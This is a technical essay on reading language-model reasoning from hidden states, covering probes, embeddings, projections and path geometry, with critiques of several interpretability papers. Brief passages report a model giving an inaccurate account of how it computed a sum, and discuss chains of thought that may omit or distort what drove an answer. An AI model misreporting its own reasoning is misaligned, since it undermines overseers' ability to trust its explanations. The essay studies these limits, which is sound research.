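# Reading reasoning from a language model's hidden states: probes and other learned proxies as measuring instruments

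## What is measured, and what stands in for it

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside neural networks. Some try to follow the reasoning of a large language model, a network that continues text, by recording the numbers it computes while it works on a problem. Nobody can read those numbers by eye, so the researchers interpret them with a learned tool: an embedding, a small trained classifier, or a second language model that describes the numbers in words. These tools are measuring instruments, and their readings can be consistent and precise even when they measure something other than the model's reasoning.

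### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $P$ and the tokens it has written so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, $p(u_t \mid P, u_1, \dots, u_{t-1})$, samples one, appends it and repeats the process. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector for every token, which in current models is a list of thousands of numbers. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) describes it as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. The paper's main test model, Gemma 2 2B, has 26 layers, so a solution of 100 tokens produces 2,600 hidden states.

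A model's chain of thought is the text it writes between the question and its final answer. Suppose a library owns 120 novels, buys 45, lends out 30 and spreads the rest evenly over 5 shelves, and a model is asked how many are on each shelf. It might write 120 + 45 = 165, then 165 − 30 = 135, then 135 ÷ 5 = 27. Writing these lines can help the model, but they are not necessarily the computation itself. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) cites theoretical work in which intermediate tokens increase what a transformer (the standard architecture) can compute. It also cites experiments in which filler tokens sometimes did as well as real reasoning text, so part of the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than the words.

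A model's description of its own method can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal path approximated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Claude gave that explanation after answering, so it is weak evidence about text written on the way to an answer. But chains of thought can also mislead. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats the visible text as an account that may omit or distort what influenced the answer.

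How much the text matters probably varies with the task. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates three things that tend to change together when a model "thinks longer": the written text, the path of its hidden states, and the amount of step-by-step computation. Wang argues that researchers should study the hidden states by default, but the experiments, which compare methods using equal amounts of compute, are more mixed than the title suggests. Working on hidden states was most accurate on grade-school word problems, working on the visible text was best on questions that required planned retrieval of documents, and extra computation was best on harder mathematics. The margins were small, between 1.9 and 3.4 points. The paper gives good reason to study hidden states, but little reason to ignore the written text.

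### Where the phrase comes from

The expression "learned representation proxies" comes from the abstract of Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, who used such proxies to plot and measure what they call reasoning flows. They start from a "concept space", an abstract space of ideas, states of reasoning and subtasks, through which a line of argument runs as a smooth curve. Nobody can observe that space. Vectors are observable, and Zhou and colleagues define a "representation operator" that delivers them:

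$$\mathcal{E}: \mathcal{V}^* \times \mathcal{I} \to \mathbb{R}^d$$

Here $\mathcal{V}^*$ is the set of all token sequences, $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of selection rules, and $\mathbb{R}^d$ is the space of vectors with $d$ coordinates. The operator takes a text and a rule and returns one vector. It needs the rule because a model produces many vectors for each text. The rule might pick the last token's hidden state, the hidden state at one layer and position, or the average over all tokens. The operator can also be a separate embedding model, a network trained to turn whole texts into vectors. Zhou and colleagues use the term representation space for the set of all vectors the operator can produce, and this set is their "empirical proxy".

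In the original sense, the proxy is the embedding or hidden state itself. Zhou and colleagues trained no probe; they averaged the final-layer hidden states over the tokens of each reasoning step. "Learned" refers to the network that computes the vectors. Others use "proxy" for the output of a trained reader. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, describes probes as turning a hidden state into a "scalar proxy" for a concept. To cover both uses, we could define a representation proxy as a learned vector, or a reading taken from one, that stands in for a quantity nobody can observe directly.

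This framework assumes a link between vectors and concepts. Zhou and colleagues suppose that the vectors are samples from a smooth curve, but concede that no experiment could rigorously verify this because text comes in discrete steps. They had their models read finished arguments rather than write their own, so they draw no link between the geometry and whether a model answers correctly.

### Three substitutions

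Researchers may make three substitutions in going from a state of reasoning to a published number, and they can easily make all three in one sentence.

A hidden-state vector stands in for a state of reasoning. In the library problem, the average vector over "165 − 30 = 135" might represent the point at which the model has worked out the remaining stock. The vector is a poor proxy if it mostly reflects that the text is about libraries, or if the selection rule has skipped the layer or token that encodes the total.

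A trained reader's output stands in for a quantity in that vector. The simplest such reader is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced for networks that classify images. They took the vector $h_k$ at layer $k$ and fitted a classifier

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

where the weights $W$ and $b$ belong to the probe, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the classes. Training adjusts only the probe and leaves the network as it was. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured, almost without interruption. The later layers had no new information about the picture, since each layer computes only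 from what earlier ones pass on. They had arranged it so that a linear classifier could get at it. A probe's score therefore depends on how accessible a quantity is to that kind of probe, which is a different matter from whether the information exists.

Klein uses simple algebra to show why a good score does not establish what a probe's output represents. The same argument applies to reasoning. Let $T$ be 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and let $N$ be 1 for a short step and 0 otherwise. Suppose one probe outputs $T$ and another outputs $T + 0.5N$. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 being chance. The second probe gives correct steps 1 or 1.5 and wrong steps 0 or 0.5, so both probes rank every correct step above every wrong one and have an AUROC of 1. But shortening a step without changing whether it is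 correct changes only the second probe's output.

Klein found the effect in real probes after training them to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service. In the training reviews, opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, among probes statistically as accurate as the best one, changing only the opinion of the food shifted the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average score gap between good and bad service. When the training data no longer linked food to service, the shift for the most accurate probes fell to between 2% and 28%. The experiments covered only two mid-sized models and tested opinions and occupations in text, not reasoning. But the mechanism requires only a correlation in the training data, and chains of thought contain many correlations.

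Finally, a summary number stands in for a property. One could define the "directness" of a chain of thought as the straight-line distance between its first and last vectors divided by the length of the path between them, or "commitment" as the step after which a probe's predicted answer stops changing. Either number can be computed precisely, but its link to the property is a definition somebody chose. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) criticises the same habit in social science, where researchers take geometric quantities such as the angle between two embeddings as direct measures of novelty, creativity or bias, even though embeddings mix the intended concept with topic, style and authorship. Similarly, a path can bend because the reasoning changed course or because the writing switched from prose to equations, and the directness ratio does not distinguish between the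 two.

### What would count as the truth

Checking an instrument requires some cases where the right reading is known. Most quantities people want from hidden states have more than one candidate for the right reading.

The claim that a probe can decode a model's answer means little unless it specifies which answer. It could be the answer the model eventually writes in this run, the one it would give if cut off now, or the spread of answers over many rollouts, which are fresh continuations sampled from the same point. These may all differ after the first line of the library problem. The model might go on to write 27, answer 33 if interrupted (165 ÷ 5, forgetting the loans), and reach 27 in nine rollouts out of ten. The probe could also be decoding the correct answer. Sun and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the same hidden states for 800 three-digit additions, half of which the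 model got wrong. The better probes reached about 92% accuracy when the label was the first digit of the model's own answer, and also passed 90% when it was the first digit of the correct answer.

An answer key shows whether a single rollout ended in a correct answer, but another rollout from the same point may end differently. If six rollouts in ten from some point succeed, chance decides whether a single rollout labels that point "right" or "wrong". The continuation value, which is the probability that a rollout from that point ends in a correct answer, describes the point better but takes many samples to estimate. A correct final answer can also follow a faulty step, so anyone who wants to know whether the steps are sound has to check them separately, which is easy for equations and laborious for prose.

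To label the logical form of each step, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 write abstract argument templates and then express each one on different topics and in different languages. The template serves as the label. These labels are very reliable, but they describe the text, while the study investigates whether the model reading the text follows its logical form. When a model writes a chain of thought freely, there is no template, so a person or another model has to judge what each step does.

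How well a probe predicts a problem's difficulty depends on how difficulty is measured. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models. The probes predicted human difficulty labels well, with a correlation of about 0.88 on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, but predicted difficulty estimated from language models' performance much less well. When they trained one small mathematics model further by reinforcement learning, the probe for human difficulty improved and the other got worse. Some labels based on performance are also noisy. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) counts a problem as easy if three independent rollouts all give the correct answer, and as hard otherwise. If a model solves a given problem 80% of the time, the problem is labelled easy with probability 0.8³, or about 51%, so no probe can predict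 the label for such a problem much better than chance.

### Three questions to put to a reading

Suppose a probe takes as input the hidden state at the second equals sign of the library solution, just before the model writes 135, and outputs 135.

A quantity is decodable if some probe can predict it from hidden states on examples outside the probe's training set. Here, the probe must get the running total right in problems with other numbers and other stories. One probe's failure does not show that a quantity is absent, because a different kind of probe may recover it. Sun and colleagues tried to recover digits with a linear formula, $\hat{y} = w^\top x + b$, which did badly at every layer. A probe that projects the same vector onto a plane and reads the digit from its angle, with the ten digits arranged around a circle like hours on a clock, did about as well as much larger probes.

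A probe's correct answer may come from the probe's own computation rather than the model's. The hidden state might contain 165 and 30, and the probe might have learned to subtract. Or the totals in the training problems might cluster, so that the probe can guess well without arithmetic. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for handwritten digits, its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Sun and colleagues examined this problem for addition. At layer 5 of their model, probes could already recover the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but no probe could predict the sum well until much deeper layers. If the probes were doing the adding, they should have been able to predict the sum as soon as they could recover the two numbers. This is good evidence that the probes weren't adding, but it isn't conclusive, because deeper layers might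 hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the probes probably sharpen partial, noisy information about the result that is already in the hidden state.

To test whether the model uses what the probe finds, researchers have to intervene on the hidden state. They can have the model solve a second version of the problem in which the library lends out 25 novels, so that 140 remain and each shelf gets 28. They then copy the hidden state at the second equals sign from that run into the original one, which is called patching. If the model now writes 140 and goes on to 28, the copied state mattered. If it still writes 135, it may be getting the total from other tokens or layers, even if the probe can find it at this one. Timing also matters, because once "135" is in the text, the model can read it there. And because patching replaces the whole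 vector, success does not prove that the model relies on the same part of the vector as the probe. More selective interventions help with that. Researchers at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, swapped the internal features for Texas with those for California, and saw the answer change from Austin to Sacramento.

Showing that a probe can decode information from a model's hidden states does not show that the model uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested Gemma on the realization effect, a pattern in how people take risks after losses. A linear probe could read the relevant condition from the hidden states, but shifting the states along the corresponding direction failed to control the model's behaviour. This is one effect in one model family, and the intervention may have failed because it was applied in the wrong place. Still, the result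 supports Wang's rule of treating a reading from a probe alone as a predictive diagnostic until a matched intervention succeeds. A diagnostic is enough for some purposes, such as warning that a model is about to make an arithmetic error like 165 − 30 = 145, whether or not the model uses the signal.

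## Choosing the states and plotting them as a path

Gemma 2 2B computes 2,600 hidden states over a solution of 100 tokens, but a plot of its reasoning might have ten points, one for each step. To make the plot, researchers choose which hidden states to keep, combine them into one vector per step, and reduce each vector from thousands of coordinates to two. Any of these decisions can change the path, and some can turn noise into a smooth curve that looks purposeful.

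### Hidden states or a separate embedding model

The vectors can come from the reasoning model itself or from a separate embedding model that takes the finished text as input. Zhou and colleagues give Qwen3 Embedding and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large as examples of embedding models. Because an embedding model needs only text, it works even when the reasoning model's developers keep the weights private. It also represents text from different models in the same vector space.

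Developers usually train embedding models by contrastive learning. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, or a sentence and its translation. Training then pulls the two vectors of each pair together and pushes apart the vectors of texts from different pairs. For a batch of $N$ pairs with vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$, a common loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(a_i, b_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(a_i, b_j)/\tau)},$$

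where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$ sets how heavily the loss penalises mismatched texts that lie close together. The loss is low when each text is much closer to its partner than to the other texts in the batch. What counts as close therefore depends on the pairs. An embedder trained on translations learns to ignore the language of a text, for instance. The lines "165 − 30 = 135" and "165 − 30 = 145" from the library problem have the same topic and almost the same characters, and ordinary training pairs give an embedder little reason to separate them.

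Suppose two models write the same library solution word for word, but one has worked out the answer before the first line and the other gets it only at the division. An embedder gives both solutions the same path because it receives only the text. Switching to another embedder changes the path, even though the reasoning model hasn't changed. The plot describes the text, using the distinctions that the embedder's training rewarded. It can help a researcher find where a long solution turns from algebra to checking. But presenting the path as the model's hidden reasoning is the clearest case of mistaking a proxy's own properties for those of the model being studied.

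### Which layer, which tokens, how much context

Researchers who use hidden states often take them from the final layer. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the last token's state at that layer as a proxy for the model's whole internal state, because the model computes the next token's probabilities from this vector alone. But a vector used to pick the next token need not keep everything the model has worked out. The model also carries forward more than this vector, since later tokens can draw on what earlier layers computed for every earlier token.

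The best layer to plot depends on the quantity being tracked. In the addition experiments of Sun and colleagues, probes could recover the two numbers at layer 5 but could predict the sum only in much deeper layers, so paths drawn from those layers would track different things in the same solution. A researcher can choose the layer using separate problems where the right reading is known, and then keep it fixed. If the researcher instead chooses the most striking of 26 plots, one per layer, the pattern it shows may be due to chance.

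Within a step, the usual options are the last token or the average over all tokens. Each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole step. But that token is often a full stop or a line break, and its state may have more to do with how the next sentence begins. Zhou and colleagues averaged instead:

$$y_t = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} h_i^{(L)},$$

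where $S_t$ is the set of token positions in step $t$ and $h_i^{(L)}$ is the final-layer state at position $i$. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one token, and some probes pool over tokens for the same reason. It also dilutes anything local. If only one token in a step of 20 encodes the running total, that token contributes a twentieth of the average. Averages over long steps also tend to be less noisy than averages over short ones, so a path may start to jump around when the writing switches from full sentences to short equations.

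The researcher also has to decide whether to give the model each step alone or with all the text before it. On its own, "135 ÷ 5 = 27" has no connection to novels or shelves, so context seems necessary for following an argument. Zhou and colleagues describe the paths of isolated steps as looking random, and the paths of steps in context as a structured flow. But some of that smoothness arises because consecutive points share most of their text. If the steps are equally long, nine tenths of the text used for the tenth point was also used for the ninth.

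The effect is strongest if the researcher averages over the whole text so far. With steps of equal length and step vectors $s_t$, the running average is

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}(s_t - m_{t-1}).$$

In a running average over all steps so far, the tenth step moves the average by only a tenth of the distance between that step's vector and the previous average, so the path slows down and seems to settle even if the step vectors are random. Zhou and colleagues avoid this artefact in their experiments by running the whole text through the model but averaging only over the tokens of the current step.

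### Whose text the model is processing

A model that rereads its own solution after the same prompt computes the same hidden states as when it wrote the solution, apart from rounding. Researchers can therefore record the states afterwards, but it matters whether the model wrote the text. Using text from elsewhere gives researchers control over the content, which let Zhou and colleagues run one argument in 20 topics and four languages. But the model might have written something different. If it was about to write 145 and the supplied text has 135, the states from then on reflect a correction that the model didn't make.

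Zhang and colleagues tested how much probe accuracy depends on which model wrote the text. They ran an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B on chains of thought from three sources: the base model, the instruction-tuned model itself, and a version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They trained probes to predict the correct answer from the hidden states, and measured the probes' accuracy as they supplied more of each chain.

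When the instruction-tuned model read text written by another model, the probes' accuracy followed the other model's curve more closely than the curve for the instruction-tuned model's own text. Length-matched strings of dots did not raise accuracy, nor did length-matched chains of thought about unrelated problems or repeating the problem up to five times. Text from DeepSeek-R1 even improved the probes' accuracy on the base model.

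Zhang and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the text affects the change in hidden states far more than differences between the models' parameters do. Some of the effect could have a simpler cause, since a good chain of thought usually ends up stating the answer, which a probe can detect. In either case, when a model reads text it didn't write, the path of its hidden states depends mostly on that text. If two models trace different paths through their own solutions, the difference may come from what they wrote, which a researcher can check by giving each model the other's solution.

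### Coordinates that outweigh the rest

Researchers often compare two states by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Large coordinates dominate it. Suppose every vector has 1,000 coordinates, of which the first is always 100 and the others are randomly +1 or −1. Two such vectors usually have a cosine of about 10,000/10,999, or 0.91, although their other 999 coordinates are unrelated. Even if those 999 coordinates all have opposite signs, the cosine is 0.82. Without the first coordinate, the two cosines would be about 0 and exactly −1.

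The hidden states of many language models have a few coordinates much larger than the rest, so a cosine of 0.9 is weak evidence that two steps are alike. Subtracting the average vector removes the effect of a large coordinate only if that coordinate stays constant. If it varies, perhaps with punctuation, researchers can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation or check whether the result holds without the few largest coordinates. These coordinates can also dominate a plot, since one with a standard deviation of 30 has a variance of 900, nearly as much as 999 coordinates of variance 1 combined.

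### Landscape of Thoughts

*Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from that of *The Geometry of Reasoning*) plots the likelihood a model assigns to each answer to a multiple-choice question as its chain of thought grows. This avoids having to choose hidden states, and the plots track something close to the answer the model would give if interrupted.

They sampled ten chains of thought for each of 50 questions per dataset and split them into sentences, which they call thoughts. After each thought, they took the question and all the text so far, $s_i$, and computed the probability of each answer option $c_j$ as a continuation. They turned this into a distance,

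$$d(s_i, c_j) = p(c_j \mid s_i)^{-1/|c_j|},$$

where $|c_j|$ is the number of tokens in the option. This is the option's perplexity: it equals 1 if the model is certain of the option, and 100 if the model gives each token a probability of 1/100. The exponent keeps long options from looking distant just because they are long.

A question with five options gives five distances. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues divided each distance by the total so that the five add up to 1. They put the distance to the correct answer first so that they could plot all questions together. They then added a landmark for each option and made a map with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane. They drew separate density maps for each fifth of the reasoning, for chains that ended correctly and for chains that did not.

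In the maps, early states were scattered and later ones gathered around answers. The team compared four Llama models on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Accuracy rose from 15.8% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 84.4% for the largest (70 billion). The larger models' states gathered more densely around the correct answer in the last fifth of the reasoning. Chains that ended in a wrong answer often settled on it 20% to 40% of the way through, while successful chains mostly reached the correct answer in the last fifth.

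To test this difference, the team fitted the line $\log d_i \approx \alpha + \beta i$ to each chain, where $d_i$ is the distance from the chain's end point at thought $i$. If $e^\beta$ is below 1, the chain moves toward the end point. Under ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the average $e^\beta$ was 0.975 for wrong chains and 1.026 for correct ones. The order was the same under three other prompting methods, and the comparison had a p-value of 0.008. This supports the claim that wrong chains approach their end points sooner. But a value above 1 means that correct chains drifted slightly away from the end point on average, which is odd if they converge late. A single slope could miss a jump at the end, though. The paper also defines the end point inconsistently, as the chain's last state in one place and the correct answer in another.

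The distances can show a model reaching the correct answer and then giving a different one, as happened in one failed chain. The question was what percentage above wholesale cost a shop had charged for an appliance, and the correct option was B, 28%. The model worked out 28% in its eleventh thought, where its distance to the correct answer fell to 0.077, and repeated the figure in the twelfth. Then it wrote that the answer was C, and the distance rose to 0.182. Such cases were rare, occurring in 9 of 500 chains from the 8-billion-parameter model.

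The summary numbers are less convincing. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues measure uncertainty as the entropy of the five normalised distances. Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread, and here the total is made up of distances rather than probabilities. If a model is certain of one option, with a perplexity of 1, and gives the other four a perplexity of 1,000, the entropy is about 1.39, close to the maximum of 1.61. If it instead gives four options a perplexity of 2 and the fifth a perplexity of 1,000, the entropy is only about 0.06. The measure therefore assigns more uncertainty to the model that is certain of one option. The team found that uncertainty tended to rise during reasoning and explained this as exploration, but the measure could also rise because the model was becoming more certain of one option.

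Their measure of consistency, the share of thoughts after which the model's top-ranked option is already its final one, is easier to interpret. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues report that larger models are more consistent, but on AQuA the smallest and largest models both averaged 0.51. The results support this claim better on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder test, where the smallest model scored 0.17 and the largest 0.52.

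The team also trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate from the distances and consistency values whether a chain would be correct. They trained it on 20 questions per dataset and used its output to weight the votes of several chains on the same question. With ordinary prompting and ten chains per question on AQuA, accuracy rose from 46% to 51% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 72% to 73% for the largest. A predictor trained on AQuA also raised accuracy on another dataset, StrategyQA, by 4.5 points, though several other transfers between datasets brought no gain. With only 50 test questions per dataset, gains of this size are uncertain.

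The most striking result was on StrategyQA with the 3-billion-parameter model, where weighted voting rose from 34% accuracy with 10 chains to 68% with 40 and 66% with 50, while unweighted voting stayed at around 30%. But StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%. If every vote was a valid yes or no, reversing the majority would score about 70%, so the predictor may have learned little more than that this model's usual answer on these questions is wrong. The low baseline might also come partly from answers that the scoring program couldn't extract, in which case reversing the majority would help less.

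### What projections distort

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common way to plot hidden states. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A two-dimensional plot uses the first two directions.

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows that almost every random walk gives the same PCA plot if the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. The walk is $x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$, where every step $\xi_t$ is random with an average of zero. The paper compares these walks with plots of how a network's weights change during training.

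This happens because random steps in a space of very many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. The squared distance between two points on the walk then depends almost entirely on how many steps separate them, and these distances determine the PCA plot up to rotation and reflection. For a walk of $n$ steps, the variance along the $k$-th component is proportional to $1/(1 - \cos(\pi k/n))$, which for long walks is nearly proportional to $1/k^2$. All the shares must add up to 1, and $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, so the share of component $k$ is

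$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first principal component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%, a total of 76%, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round up to about 80%. The first 12 components account for about 95%. A walk of only ten points gives nearly the same split, 62% and 16% by the exact formula.

The path is also smooth. At step $t$, the position along component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. The first coordinate moves once from one side to the other while the second goes across and back, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give more elaborate loops called Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely. The steps can follow any distribution with zero mean and finite variance, provided they vary in many more directions than there are steps. If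 the walk also has a steady drift, the first component captures the drift and the others look like those of a walk without one. The weights of the image classifier ResNet-50 during training produced plots much like this.

A random walk would produce a smooth curve with a clear turn and three quarters of the variance in two components. Zhou and colleagues show six answers to one mathematics problem in PCA plots, but the smoothness of these plots alone can't establish a structured flow. The contrast between isolated steps and steps in context can't establish it either, because independent random points scatter while accumulated random steps form a curve. This doesn't show that the flow is noise, because hidden states are not literally sums of independent steps. Zhou and colleagues also base their main claims on other measurements.

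If PCA only drops components, it can make two points look closer than they are, but never farther apart. A wide gap in the plot is therefore real, but points that overlap may be far apart in the dropped components.

Distances on a t-SNE map are harder to interpret. The method converts the distances between points into probabilities of being neighbours, then moves the points around a plane until their probabilities there match the originals as closely as possible. Close neighbours tend to stay together, but the size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters mean little, and a different random start can rearrange the map. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues redrew one landscape with UMAP and PaCMAP, two methods meant to keep more of the overall layout. They found the same early scattering and late clustering, which is good evidence for the broad pattern.

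It doesn't justify measuring lengths on the map, which the team also did. Their "speed" is the directness ratio described earlier, straight-line distance over path length, computed from the t-SNE coordinates. It was 0.322 for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, which had 84.4% accuracy, and 0.198 for a tree-search method with 75.8% accuracy. The team reports a p-value of about $10^{-10}$ for the link between speed and accuracy. The four reported pairs of averages have a correlation of only about 0.72, which four points can easily reach by chance, so the p-value must come from more data. Even a strong correlation would relate accuracy to a feature of the map, and we would still need to check whether that feature reflects the original distances.

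The distortion is easy to see on StrategyQA, where every question is yes/no. Each state has two distances that add up to 1, so all the states lie on a straight line. The map still spreads them over a plane, and its second dimension comes entirely from t-SNE.

### A checklist for plots

- The caption of a PCA plot should give the share of variance along each axis. For a single chain, 61% and 15% are the values to beat, and even a higher first share may reflect only a steady drift. For several chains plotted together, the right comparison is a simulation with the same number of chains and steps.
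- The same plot should appear for data without the supposed structure. A researcher can take the differences between successive states, shuffle them and add them up again. This keeps the start, the end and the size of every step, but destroys their order. Merely reconnecting the same points in a different order is a weaker test, because the cloud of points stays the same. Shuffling the sentences and running the text through the model again tests whether the order of the argument matters.
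- The pattern should survive several random seeds. For t-SNE this means new maps of the same data. For any method it also means new chains of thought, since one set of sampled solutions may be unusual.
- A number computed in the full space should support whatever the plot seems to show. If two groups of chains look separate, the researcher can compare distances within and between the groups using all the coordinates, after checking that a few large ones don't decide the result.

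## Measuring the shape of the path

Researchers can compute lengths and angles from all the coordinates of a path, which avoids the distortions of PCA and t-SNE. They usually measure how far the path moves at each step, how sharply it bends, and how directly it runs from start to end. All three measurements also depend on features that have little to do with reasoning, especially the length of the text.

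### Step differences, curvature and directness

If $y_t$ is the vector for step $t$ of a chain of thought, the step difference is

$$\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}.$$

Zhou and colleagues treat each reasoning step as one unit of time and call the difference between consecutive vectors the velocity. Taking differences removes any component that stays constant throughout a text. For example, if every vector for a German text contains the same "German" component, that component cancels out.

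To measure bending, they use Menger curvature. Three points that don't lie on a line determine exactly one circle, and the curvature is 1 divided by that circle's radius. For a triangle with area $A$ and sides $a$, $b$ and $c$, this gives

$$\kappa = \frac{4A}{abc}.$$

The points (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) form a triangle with area 1/2 and sides 1, 1 and √2, so the curvature is 2/√2, or about 1.41. Three points on a line have a curvature of 0. Doubling every coordinate halves the curvature, so raw curvatures from two models aren't comparable if their hidden states differ in scale.

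The directness ratio introduced earlier can be written as

$$D = \frac{\lVert y_T - y_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert y_t - y_{t-1} \rVert}.$$

It equals 1 for a straight path and 0 for a path that returns to its starting point. For the three points above, it is √2/2, or about 0.71.

The curvature can also be written in terms of the angle $\theta$ between two successive steps:

$$\kappa = \frac{2 \sin\theta}{\lVert y_{t+1} - y_{t-1} \rVert}.$$

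(One derivation in the appendix of Zhou and colleagues' paper has the difference between the two steps in the denominator where it should have their sum. Code that copied this slip would give an almost straight path a large curvature.)

Zhou and colleagues prefer Menger curvature to a plain angle because it combines angle and distance. But random steps in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular, as in the random walks described earlier. If two steps of lengths $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, the sine is 1 and the formula becomes

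$$\kappa = \frac{2}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}},$$

which depends only on the step lengths. Small departures from a right angle matter little. With two steps of length 1, raising the cosine between them from −0.1 to 0.1 lowers the curvature from 1.48 to 1.34, whereas doubling both step lengths halves it. A difference in curvature between two texts may therefore mean only that one of them moves in larger steps.

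### One argument in eighty versions

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a path follows the logic of an argument or its subject matter. They used the GPT-5 templates described earlier, which are 30 argument forms written in symbols, each with 8 to 16 steps. Writing out every template on 20 topics, each in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, gives 2,400 texts. The paper reports 2,430 and doesn't explain the other 30, which may be the symbolic templates themselves.

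One skeleton begins with A → B. In the weather version, A is that moisture converges over the city, and B is that thunderclouds develop. In the finance version, A is that a firm's earnings cover its interest more than three times, and B is that the firm counts as able to pay its interest. The later steps are that A holds and that B follows.

The team ran the texts through six Qwen and LLaMA models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared positions (the final-layer averages for each step) and velocities by cosine similarity, and the series of curvatures by correlation. They then averaged the results for texts with the same skeleton, the same topic or the same language. For the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, they found:

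| Measurement | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Position, sentences shuffled | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Velocity, sentences shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, sentences shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Positions are most similar between texts in the same language, while velocities and curvatures are most similar between texts with the same logic. The other five models gave similar results. For texts with the same logic, velocity similarity was between 0.15 and 0.19 and curvature similarity between 0.46 and 0.58, while neither exceeded 0.17 for texts that shared only a topic or a language.

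Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have internalised logic. All versions of a skeleton share the same abstract steps but differ in words and subject, so they argue that any remaining similarity must come from the logic. When they shuffled the sentences before giving them to the model, the similarity of velocities and curvatures almost disappeared, while that of positions barely changed. They take this as evidence that the order of the argument shapes the path.

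They also say the result challenges the "stochastic parrot" argument, which they summarise as the claim that language models don't genuinely understand language and can't acquire meaning just by learning to predict the next token. They argue that if a model tracked only surface form, there would be no reason for it to move in similar ways through a German text about weather and a Japanese text about finance. This argument is reasonable, and the agreement across model families supports it. However, in the abstract they credit next-token prediction alone, while in the discussion of the results they add standard post-training such as instruction tuning.

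### What else the versions share

A skeleton determines both the logic of a text and where its conditional sentences, bare facts and conclusions come. In the published examples, conditionals use "if … then" in English and "wenn … dann" in German. Each line begins with a number in brackets, and conclusions cite earlier lines by number. In all four published versions of one skeleton, covering two topics and two languages, the sixth step cites lines 1 and 5. If the models processed text that still contained these markers, even a crude representation of the characters would show a similarity between texts with the same skeleton.

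The skeleton also affects sentence length. In the same example, the third step is a general rule, with 15 words in the English weather version and 17 in the finance version. The fourth is a simple fact, with 7 and 6 words. Across all nine steps, the two versions' word counts correlate at 0.57 (counting each bracketed citation as a word), close to the curvature similarity of 0.53 for Qwen3 0.6B. A correlation from one pair of nine-step texts is very uncertain, but it shows that a baseline without access to hidden states might do surprisingly well.

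Sentence length could affect curvature through averaging. Suppose that the tokens' hidden states scatter independently around a common centre with total variance $\sigma^2$, and that three successive steps have $n$ tokens each. The three step averages then form a nearly equilateral triangle with sides of about $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, and its curvature is

$$\kappa \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{3n}{2}}.$$

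The curvature is 2.7/σ for steps of 5 tokens and 5.5/σ for steps of 20 tokens, although no reasoning has taken place. Tokens in a real sentence aren't independent, so the effect should be weaker. But texts with the same pattern of long and short sentences could still have similar curvature profiles.

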